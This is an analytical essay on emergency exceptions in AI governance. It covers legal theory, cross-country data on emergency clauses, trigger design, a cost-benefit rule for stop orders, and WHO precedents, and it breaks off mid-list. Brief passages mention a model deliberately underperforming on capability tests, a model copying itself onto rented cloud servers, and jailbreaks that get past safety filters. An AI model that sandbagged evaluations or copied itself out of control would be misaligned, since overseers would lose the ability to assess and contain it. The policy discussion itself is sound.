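# Emergency exceptions in AI governance: when normal rules should give way, and how to keep exceptions from being abused

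## What an emergency exception is

An emergency exception is a temporary, conditional departure from an ordinary rule, made because following the rule would cause urgent and serious harm. Medicine, aviation and public health have long had such exceptions. In AI governance, people may seek one either to lift a rule or to impose a prohibition that ordinary law lacks. For example, a hospital in the middle of an outbreak might want to use an AI tool that sorts incoming patients by risk without waiting another four months for the tool's checks to finish. Or a government might learn that a model on public sale can help amateurs break into water utilities, and want it switched off immediately even though no rule forbids selling it.

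The hospital is asking for a relaxing exception, which permits what the rules normally forbid or delay. *Article 46* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) contains one, but a tool that counts as a medical device would have to rely on the emergency clauses of medical-device law. The government wants a restricting exception, which forbids or stops what the rules normally permit. The United States used one in June 2026, when it issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline.

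Mistakes harm different people in the two cases. If the hospital's tool is bad, patients suffer, and they probably had no part in the decision to use it early. If the government has misjudged the model, the developer loses business and its customers, possibly including the engineers who defend the water utilities, lose a tool they relied on. A restricting exception therefore usually has an opponent with lawyers and a motive to contest it. Often nobody opposes the applicant for a relaxing exception, so the rule itself has to provide the safeguards.

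### The six parts

Any exception can be divided into a trigger, a decision-maker, a permitted action, limits, an end date and a later review. The US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) is a simple example that contains nearly all of these in three sentences. It makes the pilot the final authority over the aircraft and allows the pilot to break flight rules in an emergency.

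| Part | What it settles | The pilot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event, finding or declaration brings the exception into force | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action |
| Decision-maker | Who may invoke it | The pilot in command |
| Permitted action | What that person may now do | Depart from any rule in the same part of the regulations |
| Limits | How far the departure may go | Only as far as the emergency requires |
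| End date | When the ordinary rule returns | No fixed date; the permission lapses with the emergency |
| Later review | Who examines the decision afterwards | The head of the aviation regulator, who may ask for a written report |

A pilot with smoke in the cockpit may break a speed limit to reach the nearest runway, but the limit applies again once the danger has passed. The reporting duty is also narrow. AOPA's *Legal Briefing*, a column from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the duty applies only when there is an in-flight emergency and the pilot actually departs from a rule. A pilot who loses an engine and lands without breaking any rule does not have to report it under this provision.

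This is a very loose arrangement. One person decides whether there is an emergency, acts without anyone's approval, and has to explain the decision only if the regulator asks. It is tolerable in a cockpit largely because of conditions the rule doesn't create. The pilot is aboard and shares the danger. The flight has to end within hours, which also ends the emergency. Investigators can usually find out what happened with the help of instruments, radio recordings and passengers.

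Few of these facts apply to AI. An official who orders a model offline does not suffer the consequences if the order is wrong, and a hospital manager who brings in an untested tool is not the patient. An order against a model also has no natural end, so it can stay in force for months after the danger has passed because nobody gets round to lifting it. Copying the pilot rule into AI law would therefore grant the same broad permission without the circumstances that limit its use. An AI exception needs an explicit end date and a review that happens even if nobody requests it.

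### Exemptions, enforcement and changes in the law

Three other legal devices can produce the same visible result as an emergency exception, and arguments about AI rules often mix them up.

A standing exemption permanently takes a whole class of activity outside a rule. The AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. Legal writers commonly call this an exception, as Vogiatzoglou (2024) does in *The AI Act National Security Exception*. But unlike an emergency exception, it has no trigger or end date, so it covers military systems in peacetime as well as in war.

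This exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for the exempt purposes, so if the police use the same system for public security, the Act applies to it again. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can reliably draw this line. The EU's Court of Justice has distinguished national security from public security partly by time. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A company that puts a product on the market cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customers will face. The exemption also arguably goes further than EU law allows, because the same court held in 2020 that only purely governmental activity escapes EU rules on national security grounds, and the AI Act exempts private suppliers as well.

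Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover activities such as border management. Vogiatzoglou takes this fear seriously, citing the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent, but expects the exemption to have less practical effect than its wording suggests. Data protection law still applies to many of these systems, for example when the personal data came from an internet provider. A supplier that wants to sell to both intelligence agencies and police forces would also need two versions of its product, which might not be profitable. This dispute is about which activities are exempt, whereas disputes over an emergency exception are mainly about whether the emergency is real and whether it is over.

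Ordinary enforcement applies a rule to somebody who has broken it. For example, the EU's AI Office supervises certain AI systems under the AI Act. Under the Act's 2026 amendments (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Office must send a company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file on negotiated terms before it can find a breach. It must also publish its final decision, and the company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

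Officials can issue a stop order under an emergency exception without alleging a breach, so the company that receives it may have obeyed every rule. Enforcing a rule requires an official to show what the company did, while invoking an exception requires showing what will probably happen if the company carries on. That prediction often rests on evidence the company cannot see. Because proving a breach takes longer, officials have a reason to prefer the emergency route even when they suspect an ordinary violation.

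A change in the law replaces the rule for everybody. In 2026, for example, the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, policing and credit. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union published the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July, and the law entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

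The EU's legislators made the postponement by rewriting the rule, so no company has to plead an emergency to benefit from it and no authority decides case by case. It still looks a lot like a relaxing exception, because it was made under time pressure and sets new dates on which the duties begin. The rewrite took eight months, even though everyone had known about the deadline for years, which helps explain why governments want exceptions that work faster than legislation.

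### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers use different tests to decide which models qualify. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

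The US federal government tests models' abilities instead. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, so it knows early whether the California law will apply, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A test of ability comes closer to measuring what people worry about, but if the benchmark is classified, the developer has to rely on the government to learn whether its model meets the threshold.

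Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Model access is the ability to use a model without having its weights, usually by sending requests to the developer's servers. A developer who receives a stop order can cut off access within minutes, but the order won't stop copies of the weights that strangers have already downloaded, and nobody can reliably get those copies back.

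A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run separate filters that block questions about making pathogens. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets the model to help anyway. Safeguards matter for both kinds of exception. A developer might loosen them for a hospital or security team with a good reason to ask, and a jailbreak that works widely might persuade a government to restrict everyone.

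### The ordinary rules

An exception's effect depends on the rule it modifies. The EU is introducing checks that certain systems must pass before sale or use, so much of the pressure there will be to allow systems onto the market or into use before they pass. In the United States, the rules mostly require developers to publish and report, so an exception that relaxes them would change little. A US government alarmed by a model would have to find the power to stop it outside those rules.

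The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act, before anyone sells or uses the system. After the postponement, the underlying duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the duties for general-purpose models, which Cooley notes took effect in August 2025.

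California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

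New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California model, but the version in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the normal reporting time to 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration is open, and the state attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

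The 24-hour deadline in both states is the closest these laws come to an emergency provision, but it only governs how soon a developer must tell the authorities about a danger. Whether anyone may then order the model shut down depends on other law.

US federal review of AI models before release is voluntary. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order's framework may not be read as authority for a mandatory licence or pre-clearance. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The article adds that the final text doesn't specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

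Agencies finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an action follows the federal procedure or departs from it.

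## Should exceptions be written in advance?

The United States had no law designed for stopping a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 officials used export controls, which Congress had written for a different purpose. Congress could have passed a law beforehand that authorized officials to stop a model and specified a trigger, limits and an end date. Constitutional theorists have argued for more than three centuries about whether such preparation works. They mostly had wars and rebellions in mind, but they disagreed about whether law can control the people allowed to set it aside, and that question matters just as much for AI.

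### Acting outside the law

John Locke made the classic case for leaving exceptions unwritten in chapter XIV of the *Second Treatise* (1690). Legislators meet only some of the time, work slowly, and can't foresee everything, so obeying a law to the letter can do harm. In a fire, for instance, someone may need to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames from spreading. Locke concluded that the executive must have the power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law.

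The problem is that the executive also decides what the public good requires. Locke thought the people would judge, but admitted that no court could settle a dispute between them and their ruler, so their only remedy was resistance. Few people would rebel over a wrongly banned AI model. The British constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, whom Owens and Pelizzo describe as following Locke, described a more practical check. Ministers may have to break the law during an invasion or a riot, but they then depend on Parliament to pass an Act of Indemnity, a statute that retroactively makes their illegal acts legal.

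Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, turned this sequence into a general theory, the extra-legal measures model. In his view, if courts and legislators stretch the law to cover whatever officials do in a catastrophe, the precedents remain after the crisis, people get used to the new measures, and the next emergency calls for stronger ones. He argues that it is better for officials to break the law openly, explain why, and let the public approve or punish them. Since officials can't know in advance which the public will do, he expects them to hesitate to break the law without a very good reason.

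That uncertainty might be small in practice. A frightened public may forgive almost anything in the week after an attack, particularly if the people harmed are an unpopular minority. Gross can reply that forgiving an illegal act leaves the rule in place, whereas legalising it in advance changes the rule for everyone. *Legality and Morality in International Law*, a 2019 comment, also considers whether the law on governments' use of military force should expand to cover every emergency response or whether it is better to admit that some are unlawful.

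Gross's model suits exceptions that relax rules better than exceptions that impose restrictions. A hospital manager can use an untested tool, admit it and face the consequences, but an official who wants a model taken offline needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer has no duty to obey an order the official admits is illegal.

### Whether law can plan for its own suspension

The German jurist Carl Schmitt went much further than Locke. In *Political Theology* (1922) he argued that a true emergency is one the rules did not anticipate, so no rule can define when one exists or what to do about it. At most, a constitution can name the person who may act. For Schmitt, whoever decides that there is an emergency is sovereign, and the law cannot bind that decision.

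Legislators can write exceptions in advance even if they can't describe the next emergency. They can specify who declares it, who has to approve, how long the powers last and what stays forbidden. The US aviation rule on pilots doesn't list emergencies, but it specifies who decides and how far they may depart from the normal rules.

A follower of Schmitt would answer that written limits are worthless unless somebody can enforce them against the person holding the power. The usual example is Germany's Weimar Republic, whose constitution gave the president broad emergency powers under Article 48 but allowed parliament to revoke his decrees. When parliament did so in July 1930, the president dissolved it and reissued the decree. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, uses Weimar to show how easily a constitutional system can give way to authoritarians once emergency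 rule becomes normal. The episode is strong evidence against clauses that let whoever holds emergency powers dismiss the body overseeing their use, but not against every emergency clause.

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino argue that a constitution can contain its own emergency regime. Their model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. The senate called for a dictator, and the consuls appointed one for at most six months. The dictator could suspend ordinary procedures to deal with the threat but could not pass new laws, because the purpose was to restore the old order. The people who recognised the emergency were separate from the person who used the powers, a separation the Weimar constitution lacked.

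Modern emergency clauses often lack a fixed end like that of the Roman dictatorship. *Permanent Emergency* points out that they specify who can declare an emergency, when and how, but include too little about how it ends, so governments keep renewing it. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed the search for a separate emergency constitution altogether. Defenders of written clauses think better drafting can fix the renewal problem. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, for example, would require a larger legislative majority for each successive renewal. Chachko and Linos, replying to critics on Notice & Comment, propose a test for courts to apply to emergency measures, but only in stable democracies where judges actively review such measures and the powers have clear sunsets.

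Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that drafting matters much. They argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that only the executive has the information and speed to manage a crisis, and that legislators and judges know it. Legislators therefore hand over broad powers and judges defer, however the law is worded. In their view, the real restraints on a president are political, including elections, public opinion and the need to be believed. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) gives this view some support, arguing that political controls can sometimes take effect sooner than legal ones.

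Posner and Vermeule (2013), in *Inside or Outside the System?*, also warn reformers against what they call the inside/outside fallacy. Theorists often explain a problem as outside observers, assuming that officials follow their own interests, and then give advice that only selfless officials would take. Anyone who thinks legislators surrender too much power in a crisis but wants them to pass a strict emergency law has to explain why they would pass it. One possible answer is that legislators who write the law in a quiet year do not yet know who will be in office when someone uses it.

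The pandemic supplied the best evidence against Posner and Vermeule. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2021), in *The Bound Executive*, examined how countries responded in 2020 and argued that courts, legislatures and regional governments did a good deal to constrain national executives. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, are less optimistic. In many countries the top courts handled dozens of cases accusing the executive of exceeding its powers, which also suggests that executives kept trying to exceed them. The pandemic was also a fairly easy test for judges because it lasted for months and much of the evidence was public. A two-day cyberattack with classified evidence would be closer to the crisis Posner and Vermeule have in mind.

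### Incentives with and without a clause

Officials behave differently depending on whether the law includes an emergency clause. If a country has no emergency power over AI and a model does something frightening, voters will still expect officials to act, so officials will try to stretch an existing legal power to cover the case. Because that power was designed for a different problem, its limits may protect the wrong people or nobody.

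By contrast, a generous clause tempts officials to find an emergency or keep one going, because a declaration gives them powers they lack in normal times. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) includes the summary of a new chapter in which two law professors say that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". These powers are written down, but that has not been enough to limit them.

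The two temptations can occur together. An executive with a narrow emergency clause and a broad ordinary statute can ignore the clause and act under the statute.

### What happened across countries

About nine in ten national constitutions have an emergency clause, so researchers can compare the results. Bjørnskov and Voigt score each clause from 0 to 1 on six features. Three cover how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must approve it, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other three cover the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

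Leaving an emergency clause out of a constitution does not seem to stop governments from declaring emergencies. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that countries without such a clause, which usually rely on ordinary statutes, declare emergencies more often than countries with one. Among countries with a clause, governments declare emergencies more often where the clause makes it easier.

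Covid then provided something close to a natural experiment, because the same virus reached nearly every country within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt tracked 158 countries day by day and estimated what made a declaration more likely, controlling for national income, population, press freedom, hospital beds and recorded infections. The powers a government stood to gain strongly predicted a declaration. Hospital capacity made no detectable difference, even though many governments had said they were acting to protect their hospitals.

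The number of recorded infections also predicted declarations in every version of the estimate, so they overstate their results when they conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

They also tested whether governments use decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. The table gives the probability that a government had declared an emergency, depending on whether its emergency powers and its ordinary power to rule by decree were above or below the median.

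| Type of government | Emergency powers | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Below median | 79% | 41% |
| Democracy | Above median | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracy | Below median | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracy | Above median | 57% | 20% |

Democracies that could rule by decree declared emergencies less often. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees and never declared a state of emergency. India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. Both governments might have avoided formal declarations because earlier abuses had made them very unpopular. The general conclusion doesn't hold for every group in the table, however. The pattern is reversed among autocracies with modest emergency powers, and stronger emergency powers made no difference among democracies with weak decree powers.

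Bjørnskov and Voigt expected governments that declared emergencies to act against journalists more often than those that didn't. They collected 132 incidents, such as arrests and new restrictions on reporting, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The text of the emergency clause did seem to matter in autocracies. Among autocracies whose clause gave the executive few extra powers, 16% had arrested journalists, compared with 52% where it gave many.

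Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report that more people die in natural disasters where the constitution gives the executive greater emergency powers. Their data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and their estimates account for how many people each disaster affected. The power to suspend rights accounts for most of the association.

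The association doesn't show that these clauses cause deaths, because constitutions aren't assigned at random. A country with a history of strongmen might write a clause granting broad powers and also neglect its flood defences. The researchers checked whether disaster-prone countries had written more permissive clauses and found almost no correlation, but that rules out only one alternative explanation. The association is also about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, we would expect a stronger effect where governments had used them. The clause may just be a sign of how a country is governed. Still, the data don't support the usual reason for granting broader powers, which is that they save lives.

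A written clause doesn't guarantee lawful conduct either. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Violations were also more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because an executive in a hurry skips a step it expects to be slow.

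The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that more permissive clauses raised the risk. Permissive clauses therefore didn't make governments more likely to follow the remaining rules. They don't recommend abolishing emergency clauses, since countries without them declare emergencies more often. The evidence best supports a clause that grants few powers and that officials can comply with quickly.

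All of this evidence concerns whole governments and national emergencies. Exceptions for a single hospital tool or AI model are far smaller, and nobody has comparable data on them.

### The same argument about AI

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, argues for drafting early. According to the paper, rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI close to impossible for now, but a serious crisis could briefly change that. Governments that have a text ready can use the opening without having to negotiate from scratch under pressure.

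Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases. A full American-led draft was ready years before enough countries were willing to agree, so the final negotiations moved relatively quickly. For AI, they want states to settle the purpose and main duties of an agreement in advance, divide the rest into parts that governments can match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Kigali shows that having a draft ready can save time in diplomacy, but its negotiators did not have to finish within days, so it does not show that a draft would help in a crisis that short.

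Domestically, Wilkinson and colleagues want contingency powers that start automatically when pre-defined conditions occur. Officials could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict how an AI system operates, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Automatic activation removes an official's temptation to invent an emergency, but it depends heavily on how the trigger is defined. Schmitt's argument is strongest on this point, since the conditions might exclude an unforeseen crisis or include a harmless event. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "second-best" to reaching agreement beforehand.

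Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, fears that this kind of preparation will go too far. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier warns that worry about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency happens. An earlier newspaper column, *Beware of panic policies* (Frazier, 2026), urged state legislators to resist public pressure for quick AI bans. But Frazier isn't against all advance planning. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) studied how state constitutions' provisions for keeping government running might apply in an AI emergency, and asked what powers legislatures might need and for how long.

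The warning about early use is hard to apply to AI, because a restricting exception is often meant to prevent harm before it happens. A government that waits until a model has helped someone attack a water utility has waited too long. To address Frazier's concern, the trigger should require specific evidence about a specific model, since general anxiety about AI would satisfy almost any looser test at any time.

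*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how that could happen in the United States. In its scenario, a hostile state uses AI to attack the power grid or the banks. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act and the constitutional powers of the office, and AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The attack ends after two days, but the monitoring stays in place for the next emergency.

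Rozenshtein argues that presidents used to lose their reason for extraordinary powers eventually, because wars ended and crises passed. AI may let adversaries attack at any time, and that constant threat would justify permanent powers. Congress would be too slow to object, secrecy would hide the details, and courts usually defer to the president on national security. The president's own AI systems might even be the ones assessing the threat.

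Rozenshtein's own evidence casts doubt on one of his premises. The United States already had more than 40 continuing national emergencies when he spoke, so emergencies had stopped being rare and temporary well before AI could have caused that change. He also acknowledges that the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against presidents, including in several cases after the September 2001 attacks. AI would probably worsen an old problem rather than create a new one, and that problem arose largely under statutes Congress had written in advance.

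### Preparing without a forecast

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that a government must predict an emergency to prepare for it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on prediction in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Governments normally rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst ones. This can fail badly even for familiar threats. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not plan for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

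They propose asking instead what a government would have to be able to do across many different crises. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would it need to shut the computers down? Officials can answer those questions without estimating how likely the event is.

The method has three steps:

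1. Planners build a library of deliberately varied scenarios. The pilot covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm.
2. Raters take each government capability, such as containing a deployed model, and judge whether it would apply in a scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and what harm it would do to others.
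3. The government picks a decision rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and reads off its priorities.

The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, but the research team rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The raters thought governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 beforehand. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government lacking any one of those 12 might fail. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the rule counted only actions that could stop a crisis outright, coordination scored almost zero and containing a deployed model ranked first.

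Mengesha and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, and there are too few ratings to support more than that. The method is still a useful reply to Schmitt, because it suggests that legislators could decide which agency may cut off computing power, and under what supervision, without foreseeing the particular emergency. But Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out triggers, the part of an exception that officials are most likely to abuse, so the method doesn't help legislators decide when the agency may act.

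### What would have to be true

Writing exceptions in advance is the better policy if legislators can define the powers and limits without predicting the crisis, if someone other than the person using the powers is able and willing to end them, and if officials use the exception instead of a broader law. The Covid evidence is discouraging on the last condition, since many executives with strong decree powers appear to have used them instead of declaring an emergency.

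Locke and Gross would be right if officials could get results without legal authority and the public then had a real chance to punish them. In the case of a stop order, this means developers would have to comply with instructions they could lawfully ignore. Voters would also have to learn what the evidence was, which is unlikely if it is classified. Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on voters and rival politicians noticing when an order has lasted too long. They might well notice if the order covers a chatbot used by millions, but they are unlikely to if it covers a specialised model that only a few laboratories have heard of.

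Frazier's and Rozenshtein's fears would count against a new AI clause if it gave officials powers they don't already have. In the United States it may not, because presidents can already draw on very broad emergency statutes. A narrow clause could be an improvement, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using the broader statutes for the same purpose. Otherwise officials would have one more power to choose from.

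## What counts as an emergency, and who declares it

The trigger for emergency powers has to let officials act early in a real emergency without letting them act whenever they like. Legislators can base it on harm that has already happened, harm that someone judges imminent, a measured capability of an AI system, or a formal declaration.

Four kinds of trigger could give officials emergency powers over a model that can help amateurs break into water utilities. A harm trigger lets them stop the model once an attacker has used it to cut off a town's water. An imminent-harm trigger lets them act earlier, such as when police find a group using the model to plan an attack. A capability trigger requires only that testers got the model to break into a replica of a utility's control system. Under a declaration trigger, the powers begin when a named official announces an emergency.

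| Trigger | Evidence it needs | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Injuries, damage or outages, and a link to the AI system | Slow, because the damage comes first and tracing the cause takes time | Officials act too late if the harm spreads fast or is permanent |
| Imminent harm | Specific facts that support a prediction, such as an attack plan | Hours, if the facts are at hand | The evidence may be secret or ambiguous, and officials can exaggerate it |
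| Measured capability | Test results above a threshold that someone set in advance | Weeks for the tests, then immediate | Tests can miss an ability, and a high score doesn't show that anyone will misuse it |
| Formal declaration | Whatever the law tells the decision-maker to find | Minutes to months | The decision-maker may hesitate, or declare an emergency without good grounds |

A trigger based on actual harm is the easiest for outsiders to check, because injuries and outages are usually public. But it works poorly for the most worrying AI risks. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act, lists speed and permanence among the features that make a risk systemic. The European Commission (2025) writes in the chapter that some risks can outpace the measures meant to contain them.

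A capability trigger can work before anyone gets hurt, but only if the testing is already done. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests of dangerous abilities, so officials who start testing after an alarm can't expect an answer that week. Testers may also miss an ability because they didn't try hard enough to elicit it, or because the model deliberately underperformed. Thresholds also need updating, and The Future Society (2026), in its account of expert discussions in Athens, argues that incident monitoring can supply the evidence for refining and enforcing them.

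A declaration is useful because it fixes a start date and makes one person answerable for the decision. It adds no evidence that there is an emergency, so it works best combined with one of the other triggers.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests defining incidents by the developer's own safety claims instead. Before release, a developer would write down why its model does not endanger national security. Any later event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if the developer had claimed that its filters block questions about making pathogens, a jailbreak that gets past them would count even if nobody had yet misused it. This is more precise than a general test of danger, though it gives developers a reason to make vague claims.

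### How likely the threat has to be

Officials will rarely be certain that a threat is real. A simple rule says how certain they need to be: act when

**p × H × r > C**

where p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of that harm the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a model for a month would cost its developer and customers $1 billion. If the threat is real, it will do $50 billion of damage, and the stop order would prevent half of that, or $25 billion. Officials should then act if the probability that the threat is real is above 1/25, or 4%. Waiting until the threat was more likely than not would be a serious mistake.

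The rule depends on accurate inputs, and H, the estimated harm, is the easiest to inflate. An official who puts the harm at $5 trillion needs a probability of only 0.04%, which almost any frightening story could meet. People also tend to forget r, the share of the harm an order would prevent. If strangers have already downloaded the weights and an order would prevent only 2% of the harm, p would have to exceed 100%, so the order is never worth its cost.

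Real emergencies are also rare, so most alarms are false even when the test is good. Suppose a monitoring office screens 1,000 alerts a year, of which two are real threats. Its test catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts. In an average year it flags 1.8 real threats and about 20 harmless alerts, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

That is still above the 4% threshold, so the rule seems to require officials to stop a model at every alarm. They would be wrong roughly 20 times a year. In theory, the benefits would still outweigh the harms, but developers, customers and judges would soon stop believing the office.

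The rule compares a stop order only with doing nothing. Officials could first take a cheaper step, such as making the developer limit suspicious accounts and hand over logs while officials investigate. Suppose this step costs $20 million per alarm, and the investigation confirms 90% of real threats and clears 95% of false alarms.

| Yearly average | Stop at every alarm | Investigate, then stop |
|---|---|---|
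| Models stopped | 21.8 | 2.6 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 8% | 62% |
| Harm prevented | $45.0 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Cost | $21.8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Net benefit | $23.2 billion | $37.4 billion |

Graduated responses do better here because officials save the disruptive step for cases where they have more evidence. The advantage disappears if the threat moves faster than the investigation. In this example, stopping at every alarm would be better if the delay cut r from 0.5 to below about 0.32. That is a reason to have a short list of events that justify immediate action and to handle everything else in steps.

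### The World Health Organization's alarm

The main precedent for an international emergency declaration comes from public health. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls the International Health Regulations the most mature system for notifying other countries of incidents. The regulations, in force since 2007, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

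The regulations separate reporting an event from declaring an emergency. National officials ask four questions about an outbreak:

- Is it serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification, regardless of the answers. A country doesn't have to confirm the cause first, which matters because laboratory tests may take longer than a day.

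The WHO's director-general then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee advises on whether the event is an emergency and what countries should do, but the director-general decides. The committee can meet again as the emergency develops. In November 2026, for example, the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after a committee meeting.

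These criteria did not prevent a disastrous delay in 2014. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March, and the disease soon crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone. The WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior staff discussed a declaration in June but worried it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

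Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, since it would not by itself have supplied doctors or beds. But the outbreak had met the written criteria for months. The problem was that declaring an emergency would cause immediate political trouble, which the people responsible could avoid by waiting for more evidence. Officials deciding whether to stop a popular AI model would face similar pressure to delay.

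The independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response in 2015 also criticised the alarm for being either on or off. There was no formal signal for an outbreak that deserved attention and money but not a worldwide alert, so the panel suggested an intermediate level. The same problem arose in January 2020, when the committee on the new coronavirus split over whether to recommend a declaration, and the WHO waited another week.

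Countries amended the regulations in 2024 and added a level called the "pandemic emergency". It covers an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Because this level sits above the existing alarm, it lets the WHO identify the worst events but does not provide the earlier, lower-stakes warning that the panel wanted after Ebola.

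The WHO declared mpox an emergency twice within two years. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the argument that the response should start before a declaration. For AI, this supports giving officials modest powers to investigate and contain an incident before anyone declares an emergency.

### When an AI incident needs other countries

Gomez and colleagues adapt ideas from health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety to AI. Their framework sorts an incident into one of three outcomes. Assessors can escalate it, which calls for an international response, send other countries an alert, or discard it. They work through eight criteria in order:

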